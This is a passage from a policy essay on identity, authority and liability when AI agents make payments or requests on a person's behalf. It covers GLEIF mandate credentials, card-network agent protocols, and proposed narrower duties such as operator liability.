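*Provable Authority* describes each mandate as bound to the transaction by a hash and also bound to a key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the key. The paper cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a rule that each mandate can be used only once, because an attacker might otherwise present the same mandate several times in parallel.

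Bank A's travel-rule message identifies Grace but does not show what she was buying or prove that she approved it. Ana's mandate, by contrast, proves what she approved, and the hotel may not need her name to check it. The same purchase can therefore include both the evidence Karp prefers and the evidence the FATF prefers, each sent to the party that needs it.

The card networks have focused on the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, lets a merchant authenticate the agent contacting it. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses "agentic tokens", which stand in for card details when an agent pays, and a record of the user's intent. GLEIF reports that both networks have processed live agent payments since December 2025. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for checkout.

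GLEIF's mandate credential for companies' agents comes closest to a travel rule for agents. GLEIF gives the example of a chief financial officer who lets a treasury agent exchange currencies:

1. The officer, who holds a credential that proves her role, issues a mandate with a transaction limit and an expiry date.
2. The agent spots a good moment to exchange money and prepares a payment instruction.
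3. It sends the instruction to the payment provider with the whole chain of credentials, which runs from the company to the officer to the agent.
4. The provider checks the chain, confirms that nobody has cancelled the mandate and compares the payment with its limits.
5. The provider makes the payment using its own credentials, so the agent never holds the company's banking passwords.

The credential can set a monthly spending limit, but it cannot show how much the agent has already spent that month or whether a supplier was recently added to a sanctions list. GLEIF wants a separate policy engine to check such facts at the time of payment, but leaves open whether a bank, a payment network, the company itself or someone else should run it.

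More importantly for long chains, GLEIF hasn't decided whether an agent with a mandate may issue one to a sub-agent, or whether every agent needs its own directly from the company. Its proposed pilot for supplier payments excludes chains of several agents. GLEIF also regards a standard interface for receiving these credentials as critical to adoption, but payment providers don't have one.

Payment data cannot always identify the person an agent is acting for. In a variation on Ana's booking, the travel agent program's operator charges her card and then pays the hotel with its own company card. Both payments can comply with the rules, but the second identifies only the operator, because the operator is the payer. If the hotel wants to know about the guest, that information has to come with the booking.

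A correct payment record also doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose through many unauthorised payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, which lobbies for retail banks, considers it uncertain how the act applies to agents. If Ana authorised her assistant to book a hotel and it booked the wrong one, she could dispute the payment as a mistake while her bank argued that she had authorised it.

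### Narrower duties

A general duty to send the originator's identity along every chain would need all five premises, and at least two of them fail. Three narrower duties would need less:

| Duty | What the receiving service gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for consequential acts only | The originator's name for listed acts, and proof of authority for the rest | Somebody must write the list, and agents can split an act into smaller ones |
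| Records at the first operator | A reference that leads to the stored identity and instruction | It fails if the operator closes, lies or ignores requests |
| Operator liability | A company that must pay if the request was wrong | It cannot tell a service whether the originator is on a sanctions list |

The first duty follows the travel rule's threshold, but the amount of money involved is a poor measure of how serious an agent's action is. Releasing somebody's medical file, for example, may involve no payment. A list of acts that trigger the duty would work better, and might include large payments, changes to who controls an account, and the release of sensitive records. Services that handle such acts often have to identify people already, so the list would add few new checks.

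Besides protecting privacy, keeping the record at the first operator, as in domestic payments, can preserve evidence of what the user asked for. Ana's assistant is the only agent in the chain that received her words, so only its record could show whether she asked for a room in Lisbon.

Operator liability would require the least data. Britain already has a version of it for a common type of fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending money. The bank or payment firm that sent the money must usually reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the firm that received the money. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might take the same approach to fraud involving agents, but warns that firms' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

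A simpler rule would be enough for the EUR 260 room. The assistant's operator would owe Ana the extra EUR 60 and could recover it from whichever later operator broke the limit. Each company would then have a reason to keep records and choose its partners carefully, without a law specifying which fields to store. This is close to Karp's idea of responsibility that passes back one step at a time. The rule works only if the operators can pay, so small ones might need insurance or a deposit. If the liability were too heavy, operators might also drop risky customers, as banks have done.

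The second and third duties work best together, because liability gives the operator a reason to keep an honest record, and the record helps it recover the money from the company at fault. Companies could start with contracts, without waiting for a new regulator. Agents should pass on the person's identity in advance only where the service has to know who the person is before it does anything.

Under that arrangement, the hotel would receive a reference, Ana's signed approval for a room at EUR 185, and a promise from an operator that could pay. If she told the assistant to send EUR 20,000 to a new landlord abroad, her bank would send her name because the law already requires it. The list of consequential acts would matter most for requests that involve no payment. If the assistant asked a clinic for her test results, no travel rule would apply, but the clinic would need to know whose results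 they were and whether she had asked for them.
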